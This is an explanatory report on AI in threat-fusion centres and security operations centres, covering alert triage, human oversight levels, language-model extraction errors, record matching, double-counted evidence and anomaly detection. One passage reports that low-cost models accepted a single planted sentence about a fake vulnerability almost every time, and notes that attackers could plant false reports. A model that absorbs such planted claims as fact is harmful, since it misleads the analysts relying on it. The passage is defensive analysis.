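# AI in threat-fusion centres and cyber-defence: benefits, failures and human oversight

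## What are threat-fusion centres and security operations centres, and what is AI used for in them?

A fusion centre is an office where several agencies pool information about threats and turn it into shared assessments. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, investigates alerts and responds to intrusions. Fusion centres mostly handle reports about people, such as a call from someone worried about a relative, a threatening post or a stranger photographing a power station, while SOCs mostly handle activity on accounts and machines. Both have to decide quickly which of many weak signals deserve a closer look, and both now use software for part of this sorting. A false alarm in a SOC usually wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but one in a fusion centre can lead to a police visit to someone's home.

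### Fusion centres

Some American state police forces pooled intelligence before 2001, but the attacks of 11 September that year were the main catalyst for formal centres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Summary of Fusion Centers*. The theory was that combining fragments held by separate agencies might reveal a plot. The centres soon widened their remit from terrorism to all crimes and then to all hazards, as the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University recounts in *Ending Fusion Center Abuses* (2022), a critical study mainly of the centres' record on civil liberties.

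States and cities run the centres, and the federal Department of Homeland Security (DHS) contributes money, staff and access to federal intelligence. DHS's *2019 National Network of Fusion Centers Final Report* counted 80 centres with 3,082 state, local and private-sector staff. Most are police, and the rest include firefighters, public health officials, emergency managers, members of the National Guard and a few company representatives. The *2018 National Network of Fusion Centers Final Report* put analysts at a little over 45% of the workforce. DHS posts intelligence officers to the centres. DHS and NACCHO's guide for local health departments, *Local Health Department and Fusion Center Collaboration for Advancing Health Security* (2026), describes how these officers write up local information for federal agencies and bring federal intelligence back.

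Fusion centres take in tips, police reports, federal intelligence and open sources such as social media. DHS defines a tip as information from anyone, including the public and partner agencies, about possible criminal activity, whether or not it has an obvious link to terrorism. Staff can check names against large databases such as the FBI's National Data Exchange, which reportedly held over 180 million records by 2015. Its records cover witnesses as well as suspects. Some centres also subscribe to commercial data brokers.

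The centres' main outputs are bulletins to police and other partners, support for particular investigations, answers to other agencies' questions, and referrals. DHS moved its detailed statistics to a dashboard on a government network in 2019, so the fullest public figures are for 2018. That year the centres vetted 71,558 tips, passed about half (36,019) to other agencies for follow-up, and answered 428,327 requests for information. The FBI opened or extended investigations based on 186 suspicious activity reports from the centres. DHS counts those reports separately from tips, so dividing 186 by 71,558 does not give the share of tips that were real threats.

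Europe's nearest equivalent handles technical data rather than tips about people. Under the EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, member states that choose to take part designate National Cyber Hubs, and groups of at least three countries can work together in Cross-Border Cyber Hubs. The hubs pool data on attacks, software weaknesses and attackers' methods so that an intrusion in one country can warn the others, and they are expected to use AI and data analytics for this work. The European Commission's first draft in 2023 called them national and cross-border SOCs.

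### Security operations centres

A SOC monitors an organisation using software on each laptop and server that records which programs run, network devices that record connections, and sign-in services that record who logged in and from where. Most of these records go into a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which makes them searchable. When activity matches a rule or looks unusual, a detection system issues an alert.

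Suppose someone logs in with an accountant's password at three in the morning from a country where the firm has no office. A tier-1 analyst, the most junior grade in many SOCs, opens the alert and decides whether to close or escalate it, a step called triage. If the accountant is travelling, the analyst closes the alert. Otherwise, a more experienced colleague checks which files the account opened, whether it set up a rule to forward mail, and whether anyone tried other accounts from the same internet address. Response begins with containment, stopping the intrusion from spreading, for instance by disabling the account or disconnecting a computer from the network, and then moves on to repair.

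People supply leads to SOCs too. The SANS Institute, an American company that trains security staff, surveys SOCs every year, and *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) drew on 444 respondents. Alerts from laptops and servers trigger a response in 86% of their SOCs, automated SIEM alerts in 78%, and reports from ordinary users, which are similar to calls to a tip line, in 77%. Only 63% respond to evidence that their own staff found by actively hunting for intruders.

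Some companies call their SOC a "cyber fusion centre". The name usually means that the SOC has merged with the threat-intelligence team, which studies attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. Whoever opens an alert can then see at once, for example, that an address belongs to a known extortion group. Many SOCs work this way without using the name, and 80% of Crowley's respondents bring threat intelligence into their operations. A cyber fusion centre is still part of a company, and it has no police powers and receives no tips from the public. It is easily confused with the American fusion centres because they also count cybersecurity among their priorities.

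### How much material arrives

The figure that circulates most widely is that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace with their alerts. It appears in Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a SANS paper that argues for AI assistance and credits the number to the SANS survey of the year before. The company TandemTrace sponsored the paper, which uses TandemTrace's own platform as its illustration, as the SANS Institute's summary of *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) states. That summary credits a second number to the same survey, that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. But the published survey, Crowley (2025), in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, contains neither. Both may come from answers that SANS collected and did not print. Until someone produces them, the two-thirds figure is a claim in a vendor-sponsored paper and not a survey result that anyone can check.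 (Vendors sponsor the annual surveys as well; Elastic, which sells a SIEM, sponsored one edition of the 2025 report.)

Alert volumes and staffing figures suggest that SOCs are overloaded. Fuchs reports that large organisations receive upwards of 3,000 alerts a day. Crowley's 2025 survey gives ten full-time staff as the usual size of a SOC and found that 79% operate around the clock. Ten people working 40 hours each supply 400 hours a week, enough to keep two or three of them on duty at any moment. At ten minutes an alert, and with no other duties, they could look at about 340 alerts a day. Fuchs calculates that 4,500 alerts at ten minutes each would take 750 hours, or nearly 94 people working a full shift without a break. The ten minutes is an assumption, and many alerts are duplicates that take seconds, but no plausible figure would close the gap. Much of the work is also wasted on false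 alarms, which a SANS Institute (2025) survey of detection and response teams found to be their leading operational burden.

Fusion centres have a different problem: a small staff can read the incoming tips and requests for information, but not all the database records on each name, the social media posts and the bulletins from 79 other centres. The 78 centres that took part in the 2018 assessment received 71,558 tips, which averages two to three a day for each centre, along with about fifteen requests for information a day each.

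### Five shared steps, and the AI at each

Both kinds of centre work in five steps: collect, detect or combine, triage, investigate, and act. They now use two generations of AI in these steps. The older generation is machine learning in the narrow sense, in which a statistical model is trained on past examples to make one kind of judgement and outputs a score or label. The newer generation uses language models. A language-model agent is a language model that can call tools, such as log searches, over several steps before it gives a result.

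At the collection stage, older models transcribe calls, translate, and read number plates from camera images. Language models can extract names, dates and addresses from a rambling tip or a long incident report for entry into a database.

In the second step, a SOC uses machine-learning models that learn what is normal for a user or machine and flag departures from it. A fusion centre instead uses software to combine records from different agencies by estimating whether they concern the same person or event. Language models summarise several reports together and can also help build detectors. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system named Argos, in which a language model writes detection rules that people can read and audit but takes no action itself.

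The pressure is greatest in triage. An older model gives each alert or tip a risk score, but it gives few reasons and gathers no new evidence. Staff work down the list from the highest score. An agent handling the accountant's alert could look up the travel calendar, search the sign-in logs, check the foreign address against threat intelligence, and then write a short verdict recommending that someone close or escalate the case. Some products close the case themselves. The FBI, which receives some of the fusion centres' reports, is also turning to AI. In CBS News' *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says* (2026), its deputy director, Christopher Raia, presents AI as a way to identify threats and act on them sooner.

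People used to do almost all investigation themselves, helped by search tools and charts of who is connected to whom. Agents change investigation more than any other part of the work. Lazer and colleagues write that classical monitoring compares a fixed stream of data with fixed thresholds, while agents keep earlier events in memory, widen the search to related users and machines, and fetch more logs when a first finding warrants it. Because agents are this flexible, two runs on the same alert may follow different steps, and a reviewer has more steps to check.

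SOCs have automated some actions for years through playbooks, which are fixed scripts that, for example, block an address whenever a certain alert fires. An agent can choose among such actions case by case. In a fusion centre, the action is normally a document, such as a bulletin or referral, which a language model may draft and police officers or other officials then act on. Defenders also use AI before any of the five steps begins, to harden systems, which means making them more difficult to break into. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre list hardening as the first of three uses in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. The other two are detection and investigation, and automated response.

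In Crowley's 2026 survey, 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow. The other 43% used it informally, often without agreed checks on the output. The most common approach, at 38%, was to use a vendor's product without customising it. In the 2025 survey, generative language tools scored 2 out of 4 for satisfaction, near the bottom of the list. AI use in fusion centres is harder for outsiders to assess because, according to the Brennan Center, neither DHS nor the centres disclose all the data systems that staff can use.

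### Counting errors

Any system that sorts threats from harmless activity can flag harmless activity as a threat (a false positive), or dismiss or never flag a real threat (a false negative). The table shows an invented day on which a system examines 10,000 sign-ins, 20 of them by intruders.

| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 84 (false positives) | 100 |
| Not flagged | 4 (false negatives) | 9,896 | 9,900 |
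| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are real threats, here 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real threats, here 16 in 100, or 16%. Recall is the share of real threats that the system flags, here 16 in 20, or 80%. Analysts spend less of their time on false alarms when precision is high, and the organisation misses a smaller share of threats when recall is high. Lowering the threshold for an alert generally raises recall but lowers precision.

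Accuracy, the share of all items sorted correctly, is a poor guide when threats are rare. A system that never flagged anything would miss every threat, yet it would be 99.8% accurate, compared with 99.1% for this system.

The same table applies to tips about people, but it is much harder to fill in. A SOC can often tell from its logs whether a sign-in was hostile. If an agency visits someone after a tip and nothing happens, it may never learn whether the tip was wrong or the visit prevented harm. The lower left cell is the hardest to fill in for both sign-ins and tips, because few organisations review what they dismissed.

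### Where the person stands

Three terms describe how much control a person has over an automated action. With a human in the loop, the software proposes an action, such as disabling the accountant's account, and a person must approve it first. With a human on the loop, the software disables the account immediately while a person watches and can reverse the action. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews the action.

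The terms fit single actions better than whole systems. One SOC agent might close routine alerts without human review, isolate ordinary laptops under supervision, and need approval before it acts on a server that runs a hospital ward. Closing an alert counts as an action, although it changes nothing on the network. If a centre requires approval for every containment step but lets software dismiss alerts unseen, it has taken people out of the loop where false negatives arise.

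Some researchers find three terms too coarse. *A Unified Framework for Human–AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers with Trusted Autonomy* (2025) criticises many existing schemes for treating autonomy as fixed or as an on-off setting, and proposes five levels to suit tasks of different complexity and risk. Lazer and colleagues also use five levels, from a model that answers single requests to one that plans, acts and learns continuously, and they rate the top level as very high risk and hard to audit. Such scales measure what the machine can do unaided, but not whether the person nominally in the loop has the time and evidence to refuse approval.

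## How does software combine reports from many sources into one assessment?

Combining reports, the second of the five steps, involves several smaller jobs. Software extracts names, addresses and other details from each text, decides which records concern the same person, machine or group, links those records, and translates the reported behaviour into standard terms. Analysts or software then weigh the evidence and write a summary. Early mistakes carry through to that summary, so if the software attaches a stranger's record to a tip, even a careful assessment will describe the wrong person.

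### Extracting details from text

In a SOC, extraction mostly means finding indicators, the traces of an attack that defenders can search for, such as an internet address, a domain name or the hash (digital fingerprint) of a malicious file. Simple pattern-matching catches many of them, because items such as the vulnerability number CVE-2021-26855 always have the same form. Language models can also pick out who attacked whom, when and how. A fusion centre has to extract names, vehicles and dates from callers' accounts and police files. In *Artificial Intelligence Application Approaches for Law Enforcement*, a paper from the American non-profit MITRE, Bloedorn, Carlisle and colleagues (2025) note that police data arrive in non-standard formats and sit in case-management systems whose designers gave little priority to analysis.

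Models usually copy details correctly but often attach them to the wrong incident, since a report on one attack commonly mentions other groups and older attacks for comparison. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2) on 350 reports averaging 3,009 words. The models found 87% to 90% of the vulnerabilities that the attackers had exploited, but only 67% to 72% of the vulnerabilities they listed were correct (their precision). Earlier studies had reported precision of 83% to 89% on snippets of roughly 20 to 100 words. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised precision on whole reports but made the models worse at naming the group responsible.

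Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, ran newer models on 315 reports from the same collection, using the low-cost DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, with the more powerful GPT-6.1-Sol as a check. Recall was 81% to 99%, but precision was only 3% to 34%. GLM-5.3-Flash listed about 15 vulnerabilities per report when the answer key had at most two. The scoring exaggerates the problem, because the key held only the main entities of each attack and everything else counted as an error. Qian therefore had two other language models classify 360 of the extracted items, and weighted the results to represent the whole output. Background mentions made up 65.6%, relevant details missing from the key 19.9%, and items with no support in the text only 1.2%. Qian presents these as shares of the false positives, although the same breakdown includes 10% of correct items. In a police report, mistaking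 background mentions for main entities could put a witness or a neighbour on a list of suspects.

Narrower tasks produce much better results. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's o3 to turn 13,308 threat reports into database records, limited many answers to fixed lists of options, and corrected names by hand afterwards. Two experts checked 100 reports and found precision of 95% and recall of 93%. Some of the errors were true statements that the report did not contain. In one case, the model added the name of an attack's victim, the US Department of Transportation. The researchers counted such additions as errors because they wanted a faithful record of each document. An analyst would also object to them, because an added fact looks as if the report supports it and nobody can trace where it came from.

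### Deciding which records match

Two records may spell the same person's name differently, or may describe different people who share a name. Matching software usually compares records field by field and gives each matching field a weight. A shared birth date counts for more than a shared city, and a shared rare surname for more than a common one, because those matches are less likely to be coincidences. A typical system merges pairs that score above an upper threshold, keeps pairs below a lower threshold separate, and sends the rest to a human reviewer.

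Even a close match can be a coincidence in a large database. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a certain full name and one in 25,000 has a certain date of birth. If name and date are unrelated, one person in 250 million has both. If each of the 180 million or so records in the FBI's National Data Exchange belonged to a different person, a search on that name and date would have about an even chance of returning at least one stranger's record. Software can wrongly attach someone else's arrest to the subject of a tip, or miss a history of threats because it was filed under a misspelt name. Bloedorn and colleagues imagine a tool that uses patterns in the text to connect a new threat-to-life tip to two older ones, but they report no test of it.

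Machines are difficult to match because a laptop may change its internet address several times a day and hundreds of people may share one address. Attack groups are difficult to match because security companies name them separately, so APT29 is also called Cozy Bear, Midnight Blizzard and Nobelium. Suarez-Roman and colleagues reduced 4,241 group labels to 2,722 by standardising spellings and applying published lists of aliases. They treated two names as one group only if the pair appeared in three of five lists. This protects against a mistake in one list, but not one that several lists have copied from each other.

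### Linking the records and sharing them

Software can store the matched records as a graph, with a node for each person, machine, file or group and a link for each relationship. The accountant's sign-in, for example, might lead from the foreign address to a domain on the same server, then to malware that contacts the domain, and then to a group that uses the malware. Two agencies' reports with no name in common may be connected through one of these nodes. An extra name does more harm in a graph than in a list, because it creates a false connection that later searches can follow. When Qian checked the relationships extracted by models against a reference graph, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 when perfect, was only 0.05 to 0.33.

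Organisations exchange such graphs in a common format, STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which represents groups, malware, indicators and their relationships as labelled objects that software can process. Computers request and send the graphs using a protocol called TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information). The standards body OASIS approved version 2.1 of both in 2021, according to IEEE's *Cyber threat intelligence*. A separate Traffic Light Protocol label, from red to clear, sets how widely recipients may share a report.

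Converting a prose report to STIX can hide its uncertainty. Mezzi and colleagues cite a report on the group APT37 that mentions both a malicious link in a targeted email and an unknown method of attack. The STIX version lists only the link. They consider this the correct reading, but someone who receives only the STIX version cannot see that the original was ambiguous.

CISA, the American government's cyber-defence agency, runs Automated Indicator Sharing, an exchange through which public bodies and companies volunteer indicators in real time. CISA's December 2024 inventory of AI uses lists two tools in the service, one of which is a privacy filter. Submitters sometimes leave names or addresses in their notes, so a language-processing tool flags possible personal data. CISA's analysts confirm or reject each flag and delete any personal data that should not be there. The system learns from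 their decisions, and privacy experts monitor it. A fusion centre could not use the same filter on tips, because the personal details are what the tips are about.

The other tool uses a decision tree, a sequence of branching questions, to give each indicator a confidence score. The score depends partly on whether the technical details have appeared before and whether CISA's analysts have verified them. The score helps analysts decide what to review first, and CISA sends it to partners with the indicator. At the time of the inventory, CISA was only exploring generative AI for correlating whole feeds.

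### Describing behaviour in a shared vocabulary

Indicators expire quickly because attackers can change an address in minutes. Attackers' habits last longer, and defenders describe them with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that gives each technique a code. A rule that secretly forwards an accountant's mail is coded T1114.003 whichever product detected it, so a security operations centre can search for the same behaviour across reports that use different words.

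Language models have done poorly at labelling the attack techniques described in threat reports. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and two fine-tuned versions of the GPT-4o family, on tasks drawn from the daily work of Microsoft's threat-intelligence analysts. Against 1,565 expert technique labels, the models had precision of 18% to 35% and recall of 14% to 23%. In one error, a model gave the right code with the wrong technique's name. The same models were much better at extracting indicators, with precision of 69% to 88%, though one mistook the identifier of a software revision for the hash of a malicious file. These models are now old, and their results should not be taken as representative of current ones.

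Even when software maps a report to the correct techniques, those techniques seldom identify the attacker. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) found that 6.4% of threat groups in public knowledge bases had techniques specific to them. Adding techniques from the underlying reports raised the share to 14.7%. Most groups use only techniques that other groups also use, so a match in behaviour is weak evidence of who is responsible.

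### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far several pieces of evidence should change a belief. It uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. The strength of a report is its likelihood ratio: the probability of receiving it if the threat is real, divided by the probability of receiving it if the threat is not. A ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them. For independent reports, the rule is:

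posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of report 1 × ratio of report 2 × ratio of report 3

Suppose that 1% of cases are real threats, so the odds before any report arrives, called the prior odds, are 1 to 99. Three reports then arrive, each ten times as likely if the threat is real as if it is not. Multiplying the prior odds by 10 for each report gives posterior odds of 1,000 to 99, which is a probability of 1,000/1,099, or about 91%.

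Reports are independent if, among real threats and separately among harmless cases, receiving one does not change the chance of receiving another. Copies of the same report are not independent. If a caller tells both the police and a federal agency the same story, the two agencies' reports contain one piece of evidence, so the software should multiply by ten only once.

| Original sources behind the three reports | Posterior odds | Probability of a real threat |
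|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,000 to 99 | about 91% |
| Two, because two reports repeat the same source | 100 to 99 | about 50% |
| One, because all three repeat it | 10 to 99 | about 9% |

An analyst who sees three reports and assumes three sources will therefore be 91% confident when the evidence may justify only 9%. Intelligence analysts use the term circular reporting for one claim that comes back through several channels and looks like confirmation. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (Kantor, Egan and colleagues, 2017), a DHS-funded study, calls this an echo chamber. One state cyber expert told the researchers that automatically generated indicators were rated "high" once analysis or multiple sources had confirmed them. That rule works only if someone has checked that the sources are separate. CISA's score could have the same weakness if an earlier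 appearance of an indicator counts in its favour even when the new submission is a copy. It is unclear from the public description whether this happens.

The remedy is to record provenance, the chain of sources behind each claim, and count each original source once. As a modest first step, Kantor and colleagues suggest that senders label each report as a new event or a further report about a known one. Where labels are missing, software can look for repeats. Suarez-Roman and colleagues removed 547 duplicates by comparing files and then titles, years and publishers, but this would not catch an article that retells another in new words. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) instead looked for pairs of reports that shared a group or malware and had close publication dates, and set the cut-off by checking samples by hand. Both methods find repeated coverage of an incident, but two teams can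 investigate the same incident independently, and software that discards one of their reports loses evidence.

Partial dependence is harder to handle. If a second agency repeats a tip and also confirms the car's registration, only the confirmation should count as new evidence, and it needs its own ratio. A fusion centre told one system administrator in Kantor's study that finding the same indicator in the administrator's logs would raise the centre's confidence. If the indicator is an address, a match is new evidence that a machine contacted it, but not that the address is malicious.

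The ratios are often guesses. A SOC can estimate one for a detector by dividing its recall by the share of harmless activity it flags. For the invented detector in the first section, that is 80% divided by 0.84%, or about 95. Few callers or informants have a long enough record for this. Kantor and colleagues concluded that formal reasoning about uncertainty would, at that stage, be "good mathematics chasing inadequate data". They also found no clear answer to whether two reports of "medium" confidence should raise or lower the recipient's confidence. The answer depends on how much each report departs from what the recipient already believed, which the word "medium" does not convey. Avoiding double counting does not require exact ratios, however, and the example shows how large that error can be.

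### Writing the summary

A summary has to preserve separate judgements of how reliable the source is and how likely the claim is to be true. The Admiralty code, a British grading scheme adopted by the American financial sector's information-sharing centre, uses a letter for the source and a number for the information. A report graded B3 comes from a usually reliable source but is only possibly true. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for American federal intelligence agencies, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources and explain their uncertainty. It also assigns probability ranges to terms. Kantor and colleagues note that "very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%.

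Condensing a report can remove information about the source and about how certain the claim is. If a first-time caller thinks a neighbour "may have" bought a weapon and the summary reads "subject bought a weapon", the next agency has no reason to ask whether the caller has reported before or how sure they were. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that wrote 8,288 threat reports from social media posts, many of them about threats absent from public feeds. Human reviewers identified 20 reports in their sample that did not describe an actionable threat. Four of these presented discussion of a vulnerability, or of code for exploiting it, as an active attack without enough corroboration, and one presented a reposted item as a new incident.

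Fluent writing makes the loss difficult to notice. In the Microsoft test, Chen and colleagues used a language model to score descriptions of attackers out of five, after adjusting its instructions until it agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time. It gave o3-mini 4.8 for clarity but 3.0 for attributing statements to their sources. Qian also asked models for the evidence behind each item they extracted from the test reports. That evidence closely matched the original text in only 24% to 40% of cases, partly because the models substituted standard technique names for the author's words. A citation therefore helps only if someone can open the source and find the claim.

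Asking the model how sure it is does not solve the problem. Qian's models stated average confidence of 80% to over 90% when 5% to 32% of their answers were correct. Running the model five times and counting how often an item recurred worked better for sorting: precision among the most frequently repeated 30% was at least ten percentage points above the overall figure for every kind of item on the test reports. But when Qian added one sentence linking a fake vulnerability to the attack, the two low-cost models accepted it in 96% and 100% of 45 cases, and repeated runs tended to reproduce it. Five readings of one document are still one source. (Attackers could exploit this by planting false reports.)

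Inconsistency between runs is a smaller problem than overconfidence. Mezzi and colleagues repeated each extraction ten times and found that precision and recall varied by at most about 0.02, although averages can hide changes in individual answers. The variation reached 0.06 when the models described groups from memory. Suarez-Roman and colleagues ran o3 ten times on each of ten reports, and on average 13 of 16 fields had the same precision every time.

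DHS's intelligence office has set a stricter condition for AI-assisted drafts. In 2024 its second-ranking official, Avery Alpha, said that analysts must be able to name the original source for every element of an argument, according to Defense One's *Homeland Security tests AI waters with tools for intel analysts*. Alpha also wanted a person to decide how much confidence each piece of information deserves and to state the overall confidence level. The office was then piloting the tools on unclassified material, so Alpha's statement describes how analysts should work and doesn't measure how often they did.

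### What models can do, and what analysts gain

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, is one of several benchmarks that test broader understanding of threats. It includes 588 multiple-choice questions based on 45 threat reports. Language models generated most of the questions, and experts checked all of them. Each question had up to six options, several of which could be right, and a model earned credit only for selecting all the correct options and no others. Random guessing would score about 1.7%. Models scored 43% to 53% when given images of the report pages, and five to ten percentage points more when given extracted text. Models trained to reason at length had a smaller advantage than they do in mathematics or coding. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best current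 models would do.

CTIBench, from the Rochester Institute of Technology, tests models on five tasks: answering questions about threat intelligence, matching vulnerabilities to underlying software weaknesses, estimating severity, extracting attack techniques and naming the group responsible. *CTIConnect* (2025) points out that the original tests covered only a few models and gave them no way to look anything up. A later benchmark, AthenaBench, refreshes its questions from live databases, according to *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026). SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* highlights CTIBench's finding that models systematically misjudge severity, and criticises both CTIBench and CyberSOCEval for giving models evidence that has already been selected. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can reconcile conflicting reports or remove duplicates, which are central to fusion. SentinelLABS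 belongs to a company that sells security software, but anyone can check its criticism against the benchmarks' design.

The Microsoft test comes closer to real work. Chen and colleagues asked models which of 488 articles deserved an analyst's attention. Using short descriptions, GPT-4o had 99% recall and 36% precision. Those rates imply that it accepted 273 articles, including 98 of the 99 that the analysts wanted, and would have spared them the other 215, or 44% of the total. This screening took about 12 minutes. GPT-4o then spent about eight minutes per incident searching the web, and found three or four pages that added information. The team's analysts estimated that investigating one article by hand typically takes several hours. But Chen and colleagues did not time analysts who used a model and then checked its work, so the net time saved is unknown.

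The gain in coverage from combining sources is easier to establish. *A different cup of TI?* compared two leading commercial feeds on 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track, and found that their indicators overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% on average. The few indicators that appeared in both feeds reached the second about a month after the first, on average. A SOC that buys one feed therefore misses most of what the other contains. Suarez-Roman and colleagues processed a collection of about 39 million words, which would take one person more than a year to read full-time. They found little overlap between publishers, but each additional source contributed less new information, so a centre gains less and less from the work of matching and checking each new feed.

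## How does machine learning detect intrusions, and why are most alerts false?

A SOC gets its alerts from three detection methods. Signature detection searches for traces of known attacks, a trained classifier applies patterns learned from labelled examples, and anomaly detection flags departures from normal behaviour. All three raise many false alarms. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) states that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and that a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. Weak detectors cause some of the false alarms, but attacks are also so rare that even a very good detector can raise more false alarms than true ones.

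### Signatures, classifiers and anomalies

In signature detection, people write descriptions of attacks, called signatures, and software compares every event with them. A signature may be the hash of a malicious file or a rule about behaviour, such as a user setting up automatic forwarding of all mail to an outside address. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), which describes a detector that Google runs on its own staff's activity, says well-tuned rules have excellent precision and recall for the specific behaviour they target. But attackers' methods and a company's own systems change too quickly for anyone to write rules that cover everything.

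Broader rules catch more variants of an attack, but they also flag more harmless activity. Tsegai and colleagues use the term "benign trigger" for an alert in which the rule matched exactly what it was written to match, but the activity was legitimate. An accountant who forwards mail to an outside auditor would cause one. Of the 1,022 benign alerts in the set they assembled from recorded network activity, 433 came from a rule that fires on every successful login to the mail server.

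A trained classifier replaces the written rule with a statistical one learned from past events. Engineers label each event as an attack or harmless and describe it with numbers. For network traffic, each event is usually a flow, which summarises one connection by its duration and the number, size and timing of the packets in each direction. A random forest, one common kind of classifier, builds many decision trees from random parts of the labelled data and combines their votes. It can recognise a port scan, in which an attacker tries many entry points on a machine, even when the scan runs at a speed that no written rule covers, but it first needs examples of port scans or something similar.

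An anomaly detector builds a model of normal activity and scores each event by its distance from that model. Because it doesn't need examples of attacks, it can in principle catch a new kind of attack, or an employee misusing access that the company granted.

### An anomaly detector step by step

Google has used a system called Facade since 2018 to find employees who abuse their access and outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. It reads logs of who opened which document, database table or internal web page. From each event it computes two sets of features, or model inputs. The "context" describes the person, including their role, team, projects and meetings. The "action" describes the resource by who has opened it before.

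Neural networks then turn the context *c* and the action *a* into two lists of numbers of equal length, E(c) and E(a). Training moves the lists closer together when the pair comes from a real event, and further apart when the pair is an artificial one that never occurred. Google has too few recorded attacks to train on, so its engineers assume that nearly all real events are harmless and use the artificial pairs as examples of suspicious ones. The anomaly score is:

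score(a, c) = cosine distance between E(a) and E(c)

The cosine distance is small when the two lists, treated as arrows, point in nearly the same direction. An accountant would get a low score for opening a payroll file that other accountants use, and a high score for opening chip designs that only hardware engineers had opened.

Finally, someone must choose the score above which the system raises an alert. Google's engineers started from the number of cases staff could investigate, and aimed for ten a day. With about 100,000 employees, that allows false alarms for one in 10,000 of them each day (0.01%). Kantchelian and colleagues report that Facade identified simulated attackers with a false-positive rate below 0.01%. For single events, such as opening one sensitive document, the rate was as low as 0.0003%.

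Even that rate would produce too many alerts if staff had to investigate each event separately. Google's logs contain tens of billions of events a year after deduplication, and ten billion would produce about 80 false alerts a day. Facade therefore discards a high-scoring event if several people with similar colleagues opened similar resources, because they probably had a shared business reason. It groups the remaining events by person so that an investigator can read them together.

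The false-alarm rates come from real staff behaviour, but the attacks in the evaluation were simulated. In its first weeks of use, Facade also found several real malicious events that nobody had suspected. Its designers accept that such a strict threshold lowers recall. They assume that an attacker behaves unlike colleagues in the same role, so an employee who steals only files the job requires could go undetected.

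### Order and cause

Facade can score a single event, but some attacks consist of ordinary events in an abnormal order. A program makes a system call when it requests a service from the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. A mail server repeats the same short sequences of calls. A sequence model learns these sequences during normal operation and flags any that were rare or absent then, even if every call in them is common. The same method works on log entries.

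Provenance graphs also capture cause and effect. Each process (a running program), file and network connection is a node, and each link is an event, such as a process reading a file, starting another process or sending data to an address. Suppose the accountant opens an invoice, the word processor starts a script, the script copies a password file, and two days later another process sends the copy abroad. The graph connects these events in one chain, even though thousands of unrelated entries separate them in the log.

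Early provenance detectors used rules or simple statistics, and most recent ones use graph neural networks, which describe each node partly through its neighbours. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) recounts this history and identifies false positives and alerts that nobody can act on as the remaining bottlenecks. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) explains how two recent systems, Velox and Orthrus, produce an alert. Both learn from harmless activity to predict the type of event that links two nodes, and they treat an event as unexpected if they predict it badly. Each node receives the score of its most unexpected event, and the system raises an alert if that score is higher than any in a separate period of harmless activity.

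| Method | What it can catch that others often miss | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | A known malicious file, even amid ordinary activity | Anything nobody has yet described |
| Trained classifier | New variants of a familiar attack | Attacks unlike its training examples |
| Anomaly detector | Misuse of valid access, and some new attacks | Attacks that resemble normal work |
| Sequence model | Common steps in an abnormal order | Steps spread across programs or machines |
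| Provenance graph | Linked steps that are hours or days apart | Activity that the logs do not record |

### Why rare attacks make most alerts false

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how accurate a detector would have to be in a small office with a couple of dozen users. Axelsson assumed, as plausible figures rather than measurements, that the office's computers write 1,000,000 log records a day and that two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each. That makes 20 of the 1,000,000 records malicious, or 2 in 100,000.

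Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall, and *f* the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless records that the detector flags. True alerts make up *b × r* of all records and false alerts make up *(1 − b) × f*. The precision is therefore:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a detector catches every malicious record and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. If 2 out of 100,000 records are malicious, it flags both of them and about 100 of the 99,998 harmless ones. Only 2 of the 102 alerts are real, or about 2%. If the false-positive rate falls to 1 in 100,000, the detector flags about one harmless record, so about 2 alerts in 3 are real (Axelsson gives 66%).

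| False-positive rate | Real alerts per 100,000 records | False alerts (approximate) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 | about two-thirds |

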